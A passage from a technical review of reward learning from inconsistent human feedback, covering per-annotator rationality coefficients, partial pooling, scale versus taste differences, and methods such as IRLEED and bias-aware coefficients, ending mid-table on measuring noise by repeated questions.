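Separate coefficients barely helped with the faces. One likely reason is that the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed questions with large age differences. For the reading passages, an older method called Crowd-BT did even slightly better than separate coefficients, at 70.02%. It gives each worker a probability of answering opposite to the usual curve, rather than a coefficient within the curve.

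The benefit was much clearer when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side, and some deliberately gave wrong answers. As the share of spammers rose to 44% of workers, the methods that ignored reliability got much worse, while separate coefficients kept the ranking fairly accurate. Per-person coefficients therefore seem mainly to protect against very bad annotators, and add little among people who have already passed a screening.

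The theory behind the algorithm covers denser data than the face data. It requires the number of answers to grow with the number of workers multiplied by the number of items. For the faces, that product is about 37 million, roughly 150 times the number of answers. The theory guarantees only that each round comes close to the best solution for that round and that the algorithm settles at a stationary point, which may not be the best fit overall.

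*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) avoids the scale problem by dropping β. It estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, which records how often they give each label for each possible true preference, including a tie. The annotator's reliability score is the average of the entries for correct labels. This score is an accuracy between 0 and 1, so it has an absolute meaning, but it does not predict how accuracy changes with the size of the reward gap.

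### People who have answered only a few questions

A separate estimate for each person is unreliable when some people have given only a handful of answers. A hierarchical model handles this by treating the coefficients as draws from a common distribution. For person p working on task t, it can take the form

log β = μ + aₚ + bₜ,

where μ is the common mean, aₚ is the person effect and bₜ is the task effect. Effects that add on the log scale multiply the coefficient, so a person effect of 0.69 doubles β in every task.

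The model usually assumes that the person effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and some standard deviation s. It then estimates each person's log β as a weighted average of their own result and the group's. This is partial pooling, and the weight on the person's own result is roughly

s² / (s² + e²),

where e is the standard error of their own log β.

For example, if the typical β in a single task is 1 and s is 0.5, about two thirds of people have a β between 0.6 and 1.6. Two annotators in this task answer questions with a reward gap of 1, and each is right 90% of the time.

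| | 10 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| β from own answers | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Standard error of log β | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Weight on own answers | 52% | 99% |
| β after partial pooling | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The model treats part of the first annotator's high score as luck. Partial pooling also keeps the estimate finite when someone gets a perfect score. If the first annotator had got all ten questions right, their answers alone would give an infinite β, but the most probable value under the model would be about 1.9.

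However, the assumed distribution can pull estimates for unusual people too far towards the average. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2007) cites earlier work on this problem and attributes it to the thin tails of the normal distribution. In the example, a spammer with a β of 0.01 would be nine standard deviations below the mean, so it would take many answers to bring the estimate that low. If the group may include spammers, the distribution needs a separate component for them.

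*PEBS* (2026) applies partial pooling to people who score answers from 0 to 100. Some raters use a narrower range of the scale, some use a wider range, and some start from a different baseline. A reward model that doesn't account for these differences is fitted to an average rater who may not resemble any real one.

#### How much overlap the model needs

We can separate person effects from task effects only if some people do more than one task. Suppose that Rosa rates both essays and code, Sam rates only essays and Tom rates only code, and that we know the rewards in both tasks. The estimates of β are then as follows.

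| | Essays | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 4 | 2 |
| Sam | 2 | |
| Tom | | 2 |

Sam and Tom have the same measured β, but Rosa's results suggest that code halves the coefficient. According to the model, Tom is therefore twice as reliable as Sam, whose β on code would be 1. Without Rosa, nothing would link the two tasks, and Tom's result could mean either that Tom is reliable or that code is easy. In a larger project, people whose tasks overlap can provide the link, even if no one has done every task.

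If the rewards are unknown, the effect of the task on β can no longer be identified. Rosa's β of 4 on essays and 2 on code could then reflect only different units of reward for the two tasks. Sam and Tom can still be compared through Rosa, because Sam's coefficient is half of hers on essays and Tom's equals hers on code.

This assumes that a harder task multiplies everybody's β by the same factor. In the studies by Eckstein and colleagues, people's β differed far more in relative terms in the box task than in the butterfly task, which gives reason to doubt that assumption. A researcher can add a separate effect for each combination of person and task, but then Rosa's results no longer determine how Sam would do on code.

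### Differences in noise and differences in taste

Economists had to compare coefficients long before reward learning existed. In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed checking whether the weights of a choice model fitted to one dataset are a constant multiple of the weights fitted to another. If they are, the people in both datasets may have the same tastes, and the multiple is the ratio of the datasets' scale parameters, the economists' name for β. A formal test compares a model with shared weights and one relative scale against a model that fits each dataset separately.

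The same check works for two people. Suppose Ana's answers give fitted weights of 1.2 for smoothness and 1.6 for speed. If Ben's are 0.6 and 0.8, a single ratio of 2 explains the whole difference. If Ben's are 0.6 and 1.6, no single ratio does, and the comparison depends on what the researcher assumes they have in common:

| Assumption | Ana's β divided by Ben's |
|---|---|
| They care equally about speed | 1 |
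| They care equally about smoothness | 2 |
| Both weight vectors have the same length | 1.2 |

The choices could mean either that Ben is as reliable as Ana and cares less about smoothness, or that he is half as reliable and cares more about speed.

Fiebig and colleagues tested which kind of difference matters more in practice by fitting models to ten sets of real survey choices about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. One model, in which people differed only in scale, is the hierarchical model above with person effects alone. In another, each weight varied between people according to a normal distribution. A third combined the two.

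A model with scale differences scored best in all ten datasets on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The combined model was best in seven and the scale-only model in three. Scale differences alone accounted for a larger share of the improvement in the surveys about medical tests and phones than in those about simpler products. The models with scale differences also better described people who decided almost entirely on one attribute and people whose choices looked nearly random.

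Hess and Rose reject the conclusion that these models measured scale. Multiplying normally distributed weights by a random scale gives the weights a more flexible distribution, which can improve the fit by itself. In one case they give, the weights already follow a joint lognormal distribution. Multiplying them by a lognormal scale produces another joint lognormal distribution, so the models with and without the scale are identical. A model that lets all the weights vary together can also represent a group of people who differ only in noise.

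In *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, Hess and Train (2017) also show that an ordinary model with correlated weights already allows for scale differences. They conclude that the many published claims to have estimated these differences separately are wrong.

Hess and Rose exempt from this criticism models in which scale depends on something the researcher has measured, such as the source of the data, although they warn that unmodelled differences in taste can still distort the result. They also think it should be possible to separate differences in scale from differences in taste when data other than the choices help to determine the scale. Assuming that Ana and Ben share a reward also avoids the problem, because it rules out differences in taste, but the ratio between their coefficients is then only as trustworthy as that assumption.

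### A consistent person who wants something else

That assumption is reasonable when workers judge which of two people is older, but much weaker when they judge which answer from a language model is better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement between annotators sometimes reflects legitimate differences in values, and describes answers ranging from firm preferences to responses that reflect no preference.

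Suppose most annotators assign 1 point of reward to each unit of accuracy and each unit of detail. Dana also assigns 1 point to accuracy but −1 to detail, and chooses very consistently, with a β of 5. If answer A is one unit more accurate and one unit more detailed than answer B, the reward gap is 2 for the group but 0 for Dana. Dana therefore picks A half the time, and the β estimated for Dana using the group's reward is 0.

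When A is more accurate and B is more detailed, Dana picks A more than 99.99% of the time. But the group's gap on this question is 0, so Dana's answer doesn't affect the estimate. Under the fitted model, Dana appears to choose at random, but may be the most consistent person in the group.

The problem is worse if Dana dislikes detail more strongly. At −2 points per unit, Dana picks A only 0.7% of the time on the first question, and the estimated β is −2.5. A method that forbids negative coefficients will set β to zero and ignore Dana's answers, while one that allows them will reverse the answers and count them as evidence that people want more detail.

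*am-ELO* (2025) gives each annotator a coefficient of this kind in a system that ranks language models by people's votes. It suggests that annotators with negative values may be answering inconsistently or arbitrarily. But random answers would produce values near zero, so a clearly negative value from someone with many votes is better evidence of a different goal or deliberate sabotage.

One remedy is to fit a separate reward to Dana's answers and test it on answers left out of the fitting. If it predicts them well, Dana is not noisy. This takes more answers from Dana than fitting a coefficient, because it means estimating all the reward's weights instead of a single number. Asking the same questions again would also show whether Dana is consistent.

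Another approach divides each person's reward into a shared part and a personal part. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) does this for demonstrations. Table tennis players all want to win the point, for example, but one may prefer topspin and another a slower game. The method learns a task reward for everybody and a strategy reward for each style, and penalises large differences between the task reward and the combined reward. Chen and colleagues tested it in two simulated tasks and on a real table tennis robot. The method treats all the demonstrators as nearly optimal at the task, so it uses personal preferences to explain differences that a shared-reward model would treat as noise.

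### Demonstrators who are noisy and mistaken

IRLEED, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025), gives each demonstrator i a coefficient βᵢ and an error εᵢ about the reward. If the true reward has weights θ, the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model with coefficient βᵢ and weights θ + εᵢ. The model can therefore represent both a driver who steers precisely but overestimates the importance of speed and one who values everything correctly but steers badly.

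The method repeats three updates. It adjusts εᵢ until the model's behaviour has the same average features as the demonstrator's. It adjusts θ in the same way for the whole group, with more weight on people who have a high β. Finally, it measures reward as the demonstrator sees it, and raises βᵢ if they earned more than the model predicts or lowers it if they earned less. This last update uses the same matching condition as calibration, except that the method is also estimating the reward.

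With this extra freedom, the demonstrations determine only the product βᵢ(θ + εᵢ) for each person, so even the ratios between people's coefficients are no longer identified. Suppose the products for two demonstrators are (4, 4) and (1, 1). Both may act on the true weights of (1, 1), with coefficients of 4 and 1. Or both may have a coefficient of 1, with true weights of (2.5, 2.5) that the first overestimates by 1.5 each and the second underestimates by 1.5 each.

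Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that rewards other than the true one can also maximise the likelihood. They also warn that the method could set the shared reward to zero and attribute everyone's behaviour to personal errors. To prevent this, they penalise large errors, which favours the first explanation in the example. The penalty doesn't determine the reward scale, because the penalty keeps falling as the rewards shrink and the coefficients rise to compensate.

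#### Benchmarks

In a simulated grid world, Beliaev and Pedarsani tried 121 combinations of noise and reward error, with five demonstrators in each. IRLEED earned 30.3% more reward on average than standard inverse reinforcement learning, which treats all demonstrators as one expert and so can do only as well as their average. The advantage was greatest when the demonstrators were precise but wrong about the reward. Much of the gain therefore came from modelling their reward errors, and less from modelling their noise.

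They then compared IRLEED with IQ, the inverse reinforcement learning method it extends, on two standard control problems. In Cartpole, the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. When the demonstrators were both noisy and wrong about the reward, IRLEED achieved 1.55 times the best demonstrator's score and IQ achieved 0.97 times. When the demonstrators were noisy but had the right reward, IRLEED achieved 1.00 times and IQ 0.92 times, but the best demonstrator had already reached the maximum score, so IRLEED could not have done better. In a simulated moon landing with noisy and mistaken demonstrators, IRLEED achieved 1.28 times the best demonstrator's score and IQ 0.68 times.

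Two Atari games provided some human data. The researchers combined demonstrations from a trained program with recordings of skilled human players.

| Game and data | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, program only | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders, program and people | 755 | 910 |
| Qbert, program only | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Qbert, program and people | 8,182 | 9,336 |

IRLEED benefited from the human recordings, and IQ hardly did. But these recordings were made from screenshots of web browsers, so they also had different colours and a different frame rate. The result shows that knowing the source of each demonstration helps, but it is little evidence of whether the method can measure human reliability. On a simulated hopping robot, IRLEED again outperformed IQ on a mixture of good and bad demonstrations, but did worse than training on the expert's demonstration alone.

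None of these scores measures whether the estimated coefficients were correct. The comparisons also lack a version of IRLEED that learns the reward errors but gives everyone the same β, which would show how much the separate coefficients contribute.

### When a noisier person is more informative

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a learner often does better to question someone with a lower β than the person with the highest, because mistakes reveal how large a reward gap is. A perfectly rational person always picks the better option, however small the gap. A less rational person sometimes picks the worse option when the two are close in reward, but hardly ever when they are far apart.

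Suppose the learner knows that A is better than B, and that the gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. A person with β = 10 picks A more than 99% of the time in both cases, so their answer provides only 0.003 bits of information about the gap on average. A person with β = 1 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 88% if it is 2, so their answer provides 0.067 bits on average, about 20 times as much. If the learner didn't know which option was better, the more reliable person would be better to ask.

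Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern when the learner's belief about a weight follows a bell curve. A high β is best when the belief is wide or centred on zero, because the learner still has to find out the weight's sign, but a lower β is best when the belief is narrow and mostly on one side of zero. If the direction of a gap is known, the most informative person answers correctly 92% of the time, the same rate as for the best calibration questions.

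In a test on simulated restaurant recommendations, the learner had to find three weights, for cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness, by asking 21 simulated teachers with coefficients from 0 to 4. For each random pair of restaurants, it chose the teacher whose answer was expected to reduce its error most. Over 100 questions, this strategy learned the weights more accurately than always asking the most rational teacher, picking a teacher at random or always using one with β = 1. The learner began with the more rational teachers and moved to noisier ones as its estimates became more certain.

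These noisy teachers were more accurate than their β values suggest, because the rewards were on a large scale. The weights ranged from −10 to 10 and two of the features from 1 to 10, so the rewards of two restaurants typically differed by about 30. With a difference that large, a teacher with β = 0.2 picks the better restaurant 99.8% of the time. Such a teacher makes mistakes mainly on close pairs. The experiment therefore suggests that a teacher who never errs, even on close pairs, provides little information about how much the rewards differ, not that careless annotators are worth hiring.

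The learner also had every teacher's exact β, and all the teachers shared one reward. Without a known β, a teacher's mistakes determine only the product of β and the gap. With only the ratios between the teachers' βs, the learner can still infer from their mistakes that one gap is three times another, which is enough to work out how people trade cleanliness against spice. But it would first have to use some of its questions to estimate those ratios, and if the teachers' rewards differed, one with unusual tastes in food would look like a noisy one.

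## Letting the coefficient vary with the question and the context

Giving each person one coefficient still assumes that they are equally reliable on every question. But a nurse may judge medical answers well and legal answers badly, and a driver who is precise on an empty road may be clumsy in traffic. Researchers can allow for this by making β a function. It can depend on the annotator's traits, the question, the state a person is in during a task, or even the answer the person gave. For a question q, the model becomes

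P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(q) · Δ)).

Ignoring this variation can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose B's advantage over C is easy to see, but A's advantages over both are hard to notice. People pick B over C 88% of the time, but pick A over either of the others only 60% of the time. A reward model with a single β, trained on equal numbers of each comparison, assigns rewards of 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C, so it ranks B first even though most people prefer A to B.

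Xing distinguishes questions that are hard because the options are close in reward from questions that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce choices near 50–50, so fitting a single β gives a small estimated reward gap in both cases. This matters most for fluent but subtly wrong answers.

There is some evidence of this problem in real votes. With one β, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to those of A over C. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes from the website Chatbot Arena, covering 32 language models. No set of scores could explain about 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and the mixture of voters and prompts could also explain it.

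### Why an unrestricted function explains everything

In the earlier example with three options, the person picked A over B 73% of the time, B over C 88% and A over C 95%. If β can differ freely between questions, very different rewards fit these choices exactly.

| Rewards of A, B and C | β for A or B | β for B or C | β for A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 9, 0 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.3 |
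| 10, 1, 0 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.3 |

With a single β, we could infer from the choices that the second gap was twice the first, but if β can vary between questions, we can infer only the order of the options. Xing proves this in general. Any reward that ranks each pair as the majority does will fit the choices perfectly if β for each pair is set to the log-odds divided by the reward gap. We can't infer even the order if β can be negative, or if each question can have its own additive bias towards one answer, for example because that answer is longer or comes first.

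A restriction has to make different questions or people share something. For example, β might depend only on whether a question is about medicine or law. The ratios between reward gaps within each subject are then identified but, as with essays and code earlier, the ratio between the two coefficients is identified only if something links the subjects' rewards, such as a shared weight on accuracy.

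### A coefficient that depends on the annotator's traits

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, restrict β to a linear function of what is known about the annotator:

β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x).

Here x stands for traits such as age and education, ψ(x) turns them into a list of numbers, and the method learns their weights γ. The researcher chooses the offset function ψ₀(x) in advance. The reward is also linear, with weights θ, so the log-odds of an answer are β(x) · (θ · z), where z is the difference in features between the two options. One advantage over a separate β for each person is that the model can predict β for somebody who has filled in a questionnaire but not yet compared any options.

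The log-likelihood is easy to maximise over θ with γ fixed, or over γ with θ fixed, because the loss (the negative log-likelihood) is convex in each. The loss is not convex in both together. For example, when the person picks the first option, the loss is 0.02 both for a β of 2 with a gap of 2 and for a β of −2 with a gap of −2, because the product is 4 in each case. Halfway between these two points, β and the gap are both 0 and the loss is 0.69, but a convex function cannot be higher there than at two endpoints of equal value.

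Liu, Lu and Sun therefore use alternating gradient descent, which repeats two small steps:

1. Adjust θ with γ fixed. Each answer contributes its prediction error times β(x) times z, so answers from people with a high β have more influence on the reward.
2. Adjust γ with θ fixed. Each answer contributes its prediction error times the estimated reward gap times ψ(x), so questions with large gaps have more influence on the coefficients.

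They prove that if the starting point is close enough to the truth and the steps are small enough, the squared error shrinks geometrically to a floor proportional to 1/n for n comparisons. The pseudocode in the main text leaves the offset out of both steps, so an implementation should use the gradients in the paper's appendix.

The method also gives confidence intervals for the reward, which it widens to allow for uncertainty about γ. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time for the weights and 92% to 95% of the time for the rewards of particular answers. The simulated annotators were unusual, though, because the formula for β gave half of them a negative coefficient, which made them tend to prefer the worse answer.

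#### What the offset fixes

An offset that is not zero everywhere does not ensure that the data can distinguish γ from θ, contrary to what Liu, Lu and Sun say. Suppose the offset is 1 for everybody, and ψ has one column for annotators under 40 and another for those aged 40 or over. Each annotator has a 1 in one column and a 0 in the other, so the columns add up to the offset. Different values of γ and θ then fit the data equally well.

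| γ | β under 40 | β at 40 or over | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.4 and 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The offset fixes the scale only if it is not a weighted sum of the other columns. Dropping the column for younger annotators is enough to meet this condition here. Their β is then 1 by definition, and the older group's is 1.25. Every coefficient is therefore relative to that of a baseline group.

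The proofs still hold because another assumption rules out the case where the other columns can reproduce the offset and the data therefore contain no information about the scale. This assumption, weak coupling, requires the part of the information matrix that links θ and γ to be small compared with the parts for θ and γ alone. Algebraically, the other columns can reproduce the offset only if the coupling is at least min(λ_φ, λ_ψ)/c₀, where the two λs measure how much the features and traits vary and c₀ is a constant from the proof. The assumption keeps the coupling below a sixth of that amount. A further assumption that the paper uses for the confidence intervals also rules out this case.

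But weak coupling also excludes many cases in which the scale is identified. If traits are independent of the questions and no β is negative, the same algebra shows that weak coupling limits how common a yes-or-no trait in ψ can be. When people with the trait are about as reliable as everyone else, they must make up less than 1/36 of the annotators, or about 3%. The example with the younger group as the baseline would fail this condition unless almost everyone was under 40. The method may still work there, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

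#### Results on human ratings

Liu, Lu and Sun then applied the method to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from several language models. They turned the ratings into 42,306 comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. They used a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to produce 2,048 features for each answer. Some of the estimated effects on β follow.

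| Trait | Effect on β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35–44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Aged 45–54 | 0.252 | 0.247 to 0.257 |
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure about having used language models directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

The offset was the first trait column, which the paper does not name. That column's effect is fixed at 1, so the other effects are relative to it. Unless the column is the same for everybody, the model also implies that someone in the baseline category for every trait has a β of 0 and chooses at random.

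The reported intervals look too narrow. With known rewards, n ideal comparisons leave a standard error of about 1.5β/√n, as derived in the discussion of calibration. If β is about 1, all 42,306 comparisons would give an interval of ±0.014, and each age group should have a wider one because it supplied only some of them. The reported intervals for age are about ±0.005, which would be possible only if the coefficients were much smaller than 1. The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent, but the average person supplied 28, so the correct intervals are probably wider still. With wider intervals, the age effects might still be clear, but the effect of fluent English probably would not be.

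Even precise estimates would not show that older annotators judge more carefully, because the model assumes that people in 75 countries share one reward. A group whose tastes differ from that reward will appear less reliable. In their survey, Liu, Shi and Sun describe the variation between PRISM's users as a scientific signal rather than a nuisance. They argue that researchers must first decide whether they want the average person's reward, a subgroup's, an individual's, or a compromise that is robust to disagreement.

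Liu, Lu and Sun also used the reward model to choose among up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. Picking the answer with the highest lower confidence limit, instead of the highest estimate, did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, mostly by less than 3%. Another reward model, not people, scored the answers. This experiment supports taking uncertainty into account but does not show that a varying β helps, because it did not include a comparison with a reward model that used the same β for everyone.

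### Expertise that depends on the question or the state

The idea that a person's reliability depends on the question appeared earlier in work on choosing whom to ask. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that one summarisation project trained some people to evaluate summaries of Reddit posts and others to evaluate summaries of news articles. In their model, a teacher's β peaks at 1 for comparisons in the teacher's speciality and falls off along a bell curve:

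β(q) = exp(−‖b · (g(q) − c)‖²),

where g(q) summarises the two clips in the comparison, c is the centre of the speciality and b determines how narrow it is.

They tested this with four simulated teachers and PEBBLE, an algorithm that trains simulated robots from comparisons. The table shows the mean reward at the end of training and its standard deviation over five runs.

| Teacher and choice of questions | Balancing a pole | Walking |
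|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, questions the reward models disagree on | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β, questions the reward models disagree on | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β, similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β, both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the best teacher clearly helped in the walking task. The improvement in the pole task is less certain, since the difference is 360 and its standard error is about 210. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried comparing similar clips because a comparison between clips from two different specialities can have a low β for every teacher. Choosing only similar clips seems to have produced uninformative questions in the pole task, and adding the disagreement criterion avoided this.

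The algorithm was given every teacher's β, which would not be possible with people. Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that estimating expertise seemed challenging in their first attempts. One of their suggestions is to measure how much a teacher's answers to similar questions vary.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) models demonstrations with a β that depends on the state. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to exp(Σ β(s) · R(s)), where R(s) is the reward in state s and the sum runs over the states in the trajectory. Both β and R are weighted sums of the same features. With one demonstrator, swapping the two sets of weights leaves every product unchanged, so the demonstrations do not show which set describes the reward and which describes reliability. Lerner proposes observing several people who have the same reward but differ in reliability, since the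 factor they have in common must be the reward. The paper describes experiments with people, but Lerner did not run them.

Because β multiplies the reward within the sum in this formula, the model also predicts that people care little about what happens in states where their β is low. But a learner driver may steer badly in traffic and still care a great deal about not crashing there.

*Asking Smarter Questions* does not estimate the coefficients but sets them according to what the robot tells the person to focus on. If the robot asks the person to focus on how close the arm gets to people, it keeps the usual β for that feature and sets the coefficients of the others to 0. In a study with 12 people, such instructions significantly improved the learnt reward after ten questions and reduced the reported workload. In simulations, however, the benefit faded or reversed after more questions when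 only one feature needed attention. Answers about a single feature do not show how much it matters relative to the others. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. The method also assumes that people ignore everything else when told to.

### Response times as extra evidence

Response time can reveal information that the answer does not. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The true gap between the bars' distances from the target was known, so each person's β could be measured, and it ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 per unit of the gap. A single answer carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), whereas the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

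*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard model of such decisions, the drift-diffusion model, to recover reward gaps. Evidence for one option builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap, with random fluctuations, until it reaches an upper or a lower limit. If the limits are at a and −a and the fluctuations have unit variance, then

log-odds = 2aΔ and average time = (a/Δ) · tanh(aΔ).

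The coefficient β is 2a, so it measures how much evidence the person waits for. Suppose two people each pick A over B 73% of the time. One has limits at ±0.5 and a gap of 1, and the other has limits at ±1 and a gap of 0.5. The second person takes four times as long on average, so we can use response times along with the answers to distinguish caution from the size of the gap.

Response times do not separate the gap from attention. If someone notices only half of a difference, evidence builds up at half the rate, which changes both the answers and the times exactly as halving the gap would. So response times can help with annotators who rush, but a large difference that people hardly notice can still look like a close call, which is the case that worries Xing most.

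### Lowering the coefficient for answers that look biased

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter and colleagues make β depend on the annotator's answer, so that the reward model learns less from biased answers. One of their examples is the well-known puzzle about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be true.

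A language model, which they call the judge, gives each chosen answer a score D between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to reflect a cognitive bias. A logistic formula turns the score into a coefficient:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (t − D))).

For the larger of the two datasets, the threshold t was 0.4 and the steepness k was 30. With these values, a score of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95 and a score of 0.5 gives 0.05, so β falls from near 1 to near 0 within a narrow range around the threshold.

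If the coefficient depends on which answer the person gives, the formula's probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose A's reward is 2 higher than B's, and β is 1 when the person picks A and 0.1 when they pick B. The formula then gives A a probability of 88% and B a probability of 45%, for a total of 133%. The method is better understood as a way to control how much each answer affects training than as a model of how people choose.

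#### Scaling the gap or weighting the loss

β can reduce an answer's influence in two ways. It can multiply the reward gap, which gives a loss of −ln σ(βΔ), where Δ is the fitted gap in favour of the chosen answer, or it can multiply the whole loss, which gives −β · ln σ(Δ). Horter and colleagues often write of giving biased answers less weight, which could mean either, but the loss in their training settings has β inside the logistic function, so they scale the gap.

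The table shows how strongly one answer pushes the fitted gap upwards when β is 0.2.

| Fitted gap | Scaling the gap | Weighting the loss |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.146 | 0.199 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.0013 |

The methods produce similar updates when the answer contradicts the reward model. When the reward model already strongly supports the answer, scaling produces an update about 40 times as large, because it still gives the person only a 73% chance of choosing that answer.

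This difference changes the reward gap that training produces. If every answer to a question has a β of 0.2 and 73% of people pick A, scaling leads to a gap of 5, while weighting leads to a gap of 1. Scaling is right if people are noisy, because noisy people would agree that often only if the gap was large. It is wrong if they share a bias. Suppose 90% of annotators fall for the Linda puzzle and every answer, right or wrong, gets a β of 0.2. Scaling then gives the wrong answer an advantage of 11, and weighting gives it 2.2. Lowering β for a whole question because its answers are suspect can therefore increase the wrong answer's advantage in a reward model that scales the gap.

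The method needs different coefficients for different answers to the same question. If three annotators give the biased answer and one gives the correct answer, the reward model scores the correct answer higher only if that answer's β is more than three times the biased answer's. This holds for both scaling and weighting, since their gradients are equal when the reward gap is 0.

A test by Horter and colleagues supports this. When β depended only on how likely the question was to cause bias, the trained model answered 9.4% of questions correctly, about the same as with a fixed β of 1 (9.9%). When β depended on the chosen answer, the model answered 54.6% correctly.

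#### Results with simulated labels

Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases. CogBias has about 30,000 test cases, and they used the ones covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to one correct and one biased answer, and assigned the preference labels themselves rather than collecting them from people. In the main experiments, they marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it to fine-tune a language model with 7 billion parameters.

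| Share of biased to correct labels in CogBias | Correct with β = 1 | Correct with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3:1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5:1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered 42.4% correctly. On BRU, with a 3:1 share, the varying β gave 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for the fixed values. That was 8.3 points better than the original model, but the test had only 21 questions and the difference was not significant. Fixed coefficients of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, as expected, because a reward model can offset a constant β by rescaling its rewards. Random coefficients did not help either. Performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not change significantly.

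These results show that the method can recover correct answers when a judge can recognise them. They provide little evidence about human annotators, because the labels contain only one type of error, the one the judge looks for. Real annotators also disagree because of taste, fatigue or missing knowledge, and many of their questions have no correct answer.

The judge also supplies most of the useful information. There are three biased labels for every correct one, so following the labels alone leads to the wrong answer. On CogBias, the researchers used 20 labelled examples per bias to reverse the judge's scores for biases on which it was systematically wrong. The judge then identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs. For the 21 biases on which the judge's accuracy was above 85%, the trained model improved by more than 80 points over the fixed β. For the four on which the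 judge's accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most 1 point. The evaluation lacks an important comparison with a model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, which would show whether the annotators' labels added anything.

Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57% and found that the changes in β still did more good than harm on average. But they only recalculated the coefficients, without retraining the model. Their measure also does not take into account that a correct answer must have more than three times the β of a biased one to win at a 3:1 share.

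#### Whose judgement counts

The main objection is that the judge may replace the annotators' values with its own. Under the formula for CogBias, an answer with a score of 0.3 has 20 times the β of one with a score of 0.5, so a small difference in the judge's scores can let one annotator outweigh 19 others. If most annotators prefer a doctor's gentle explanation to a blunt list of risks, a judge might attribute their choice to framing bias (being swayed by wording), although they may simply value kindness. The reward model would then learn to favor bluntness, and its developers might describe this as removing noise.

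Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that a language model should not pass on mental shortcuts to users who may accept its answers with little questioning.

The reply is convincing for the Linda puzzle, because probability theory settles the answer and most people would probably accept the correction. It is weaker for biases that involve values. Someone who finishes a disappointing project may be committing the sunk-cost fallacy, or may care about keeping a promise. The formula also does not limit the method to well-studied situations, since a judge can score any comparison.

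Developers could reduce the risk by using the judge only on questions with checkable answers and by reviewing every case where it overturns a majority. They could also explain the suspected bias to some of the annotators and ask them to choose again. If most keep their original answer, the judge has probably misclassified a preference as an error.

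## Measuring noise by asking the same question again

If a person picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Thursday, and their preference has not changed, one of the answers was a mistake. A researcher can count such reversals without knowing which answer was right, so repeating questions measures noise without the assigned rewards that calibration requires.

### From matching answers to a coefficient

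Suppose a person picks the better of two options with probability p, and answers the same question twice, independently. The answers match if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The consistency rate c is therefore

c = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2,

and under the Boltzmann model βΔ = ln(p / (1 − p)). If the answers match 82% of the time, the square root is 0.8, p is 0.9, and βΔ is ln 9, or about 2.2.

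| Consistency rate | Picks the better option | βΔ |
|---|---|---|
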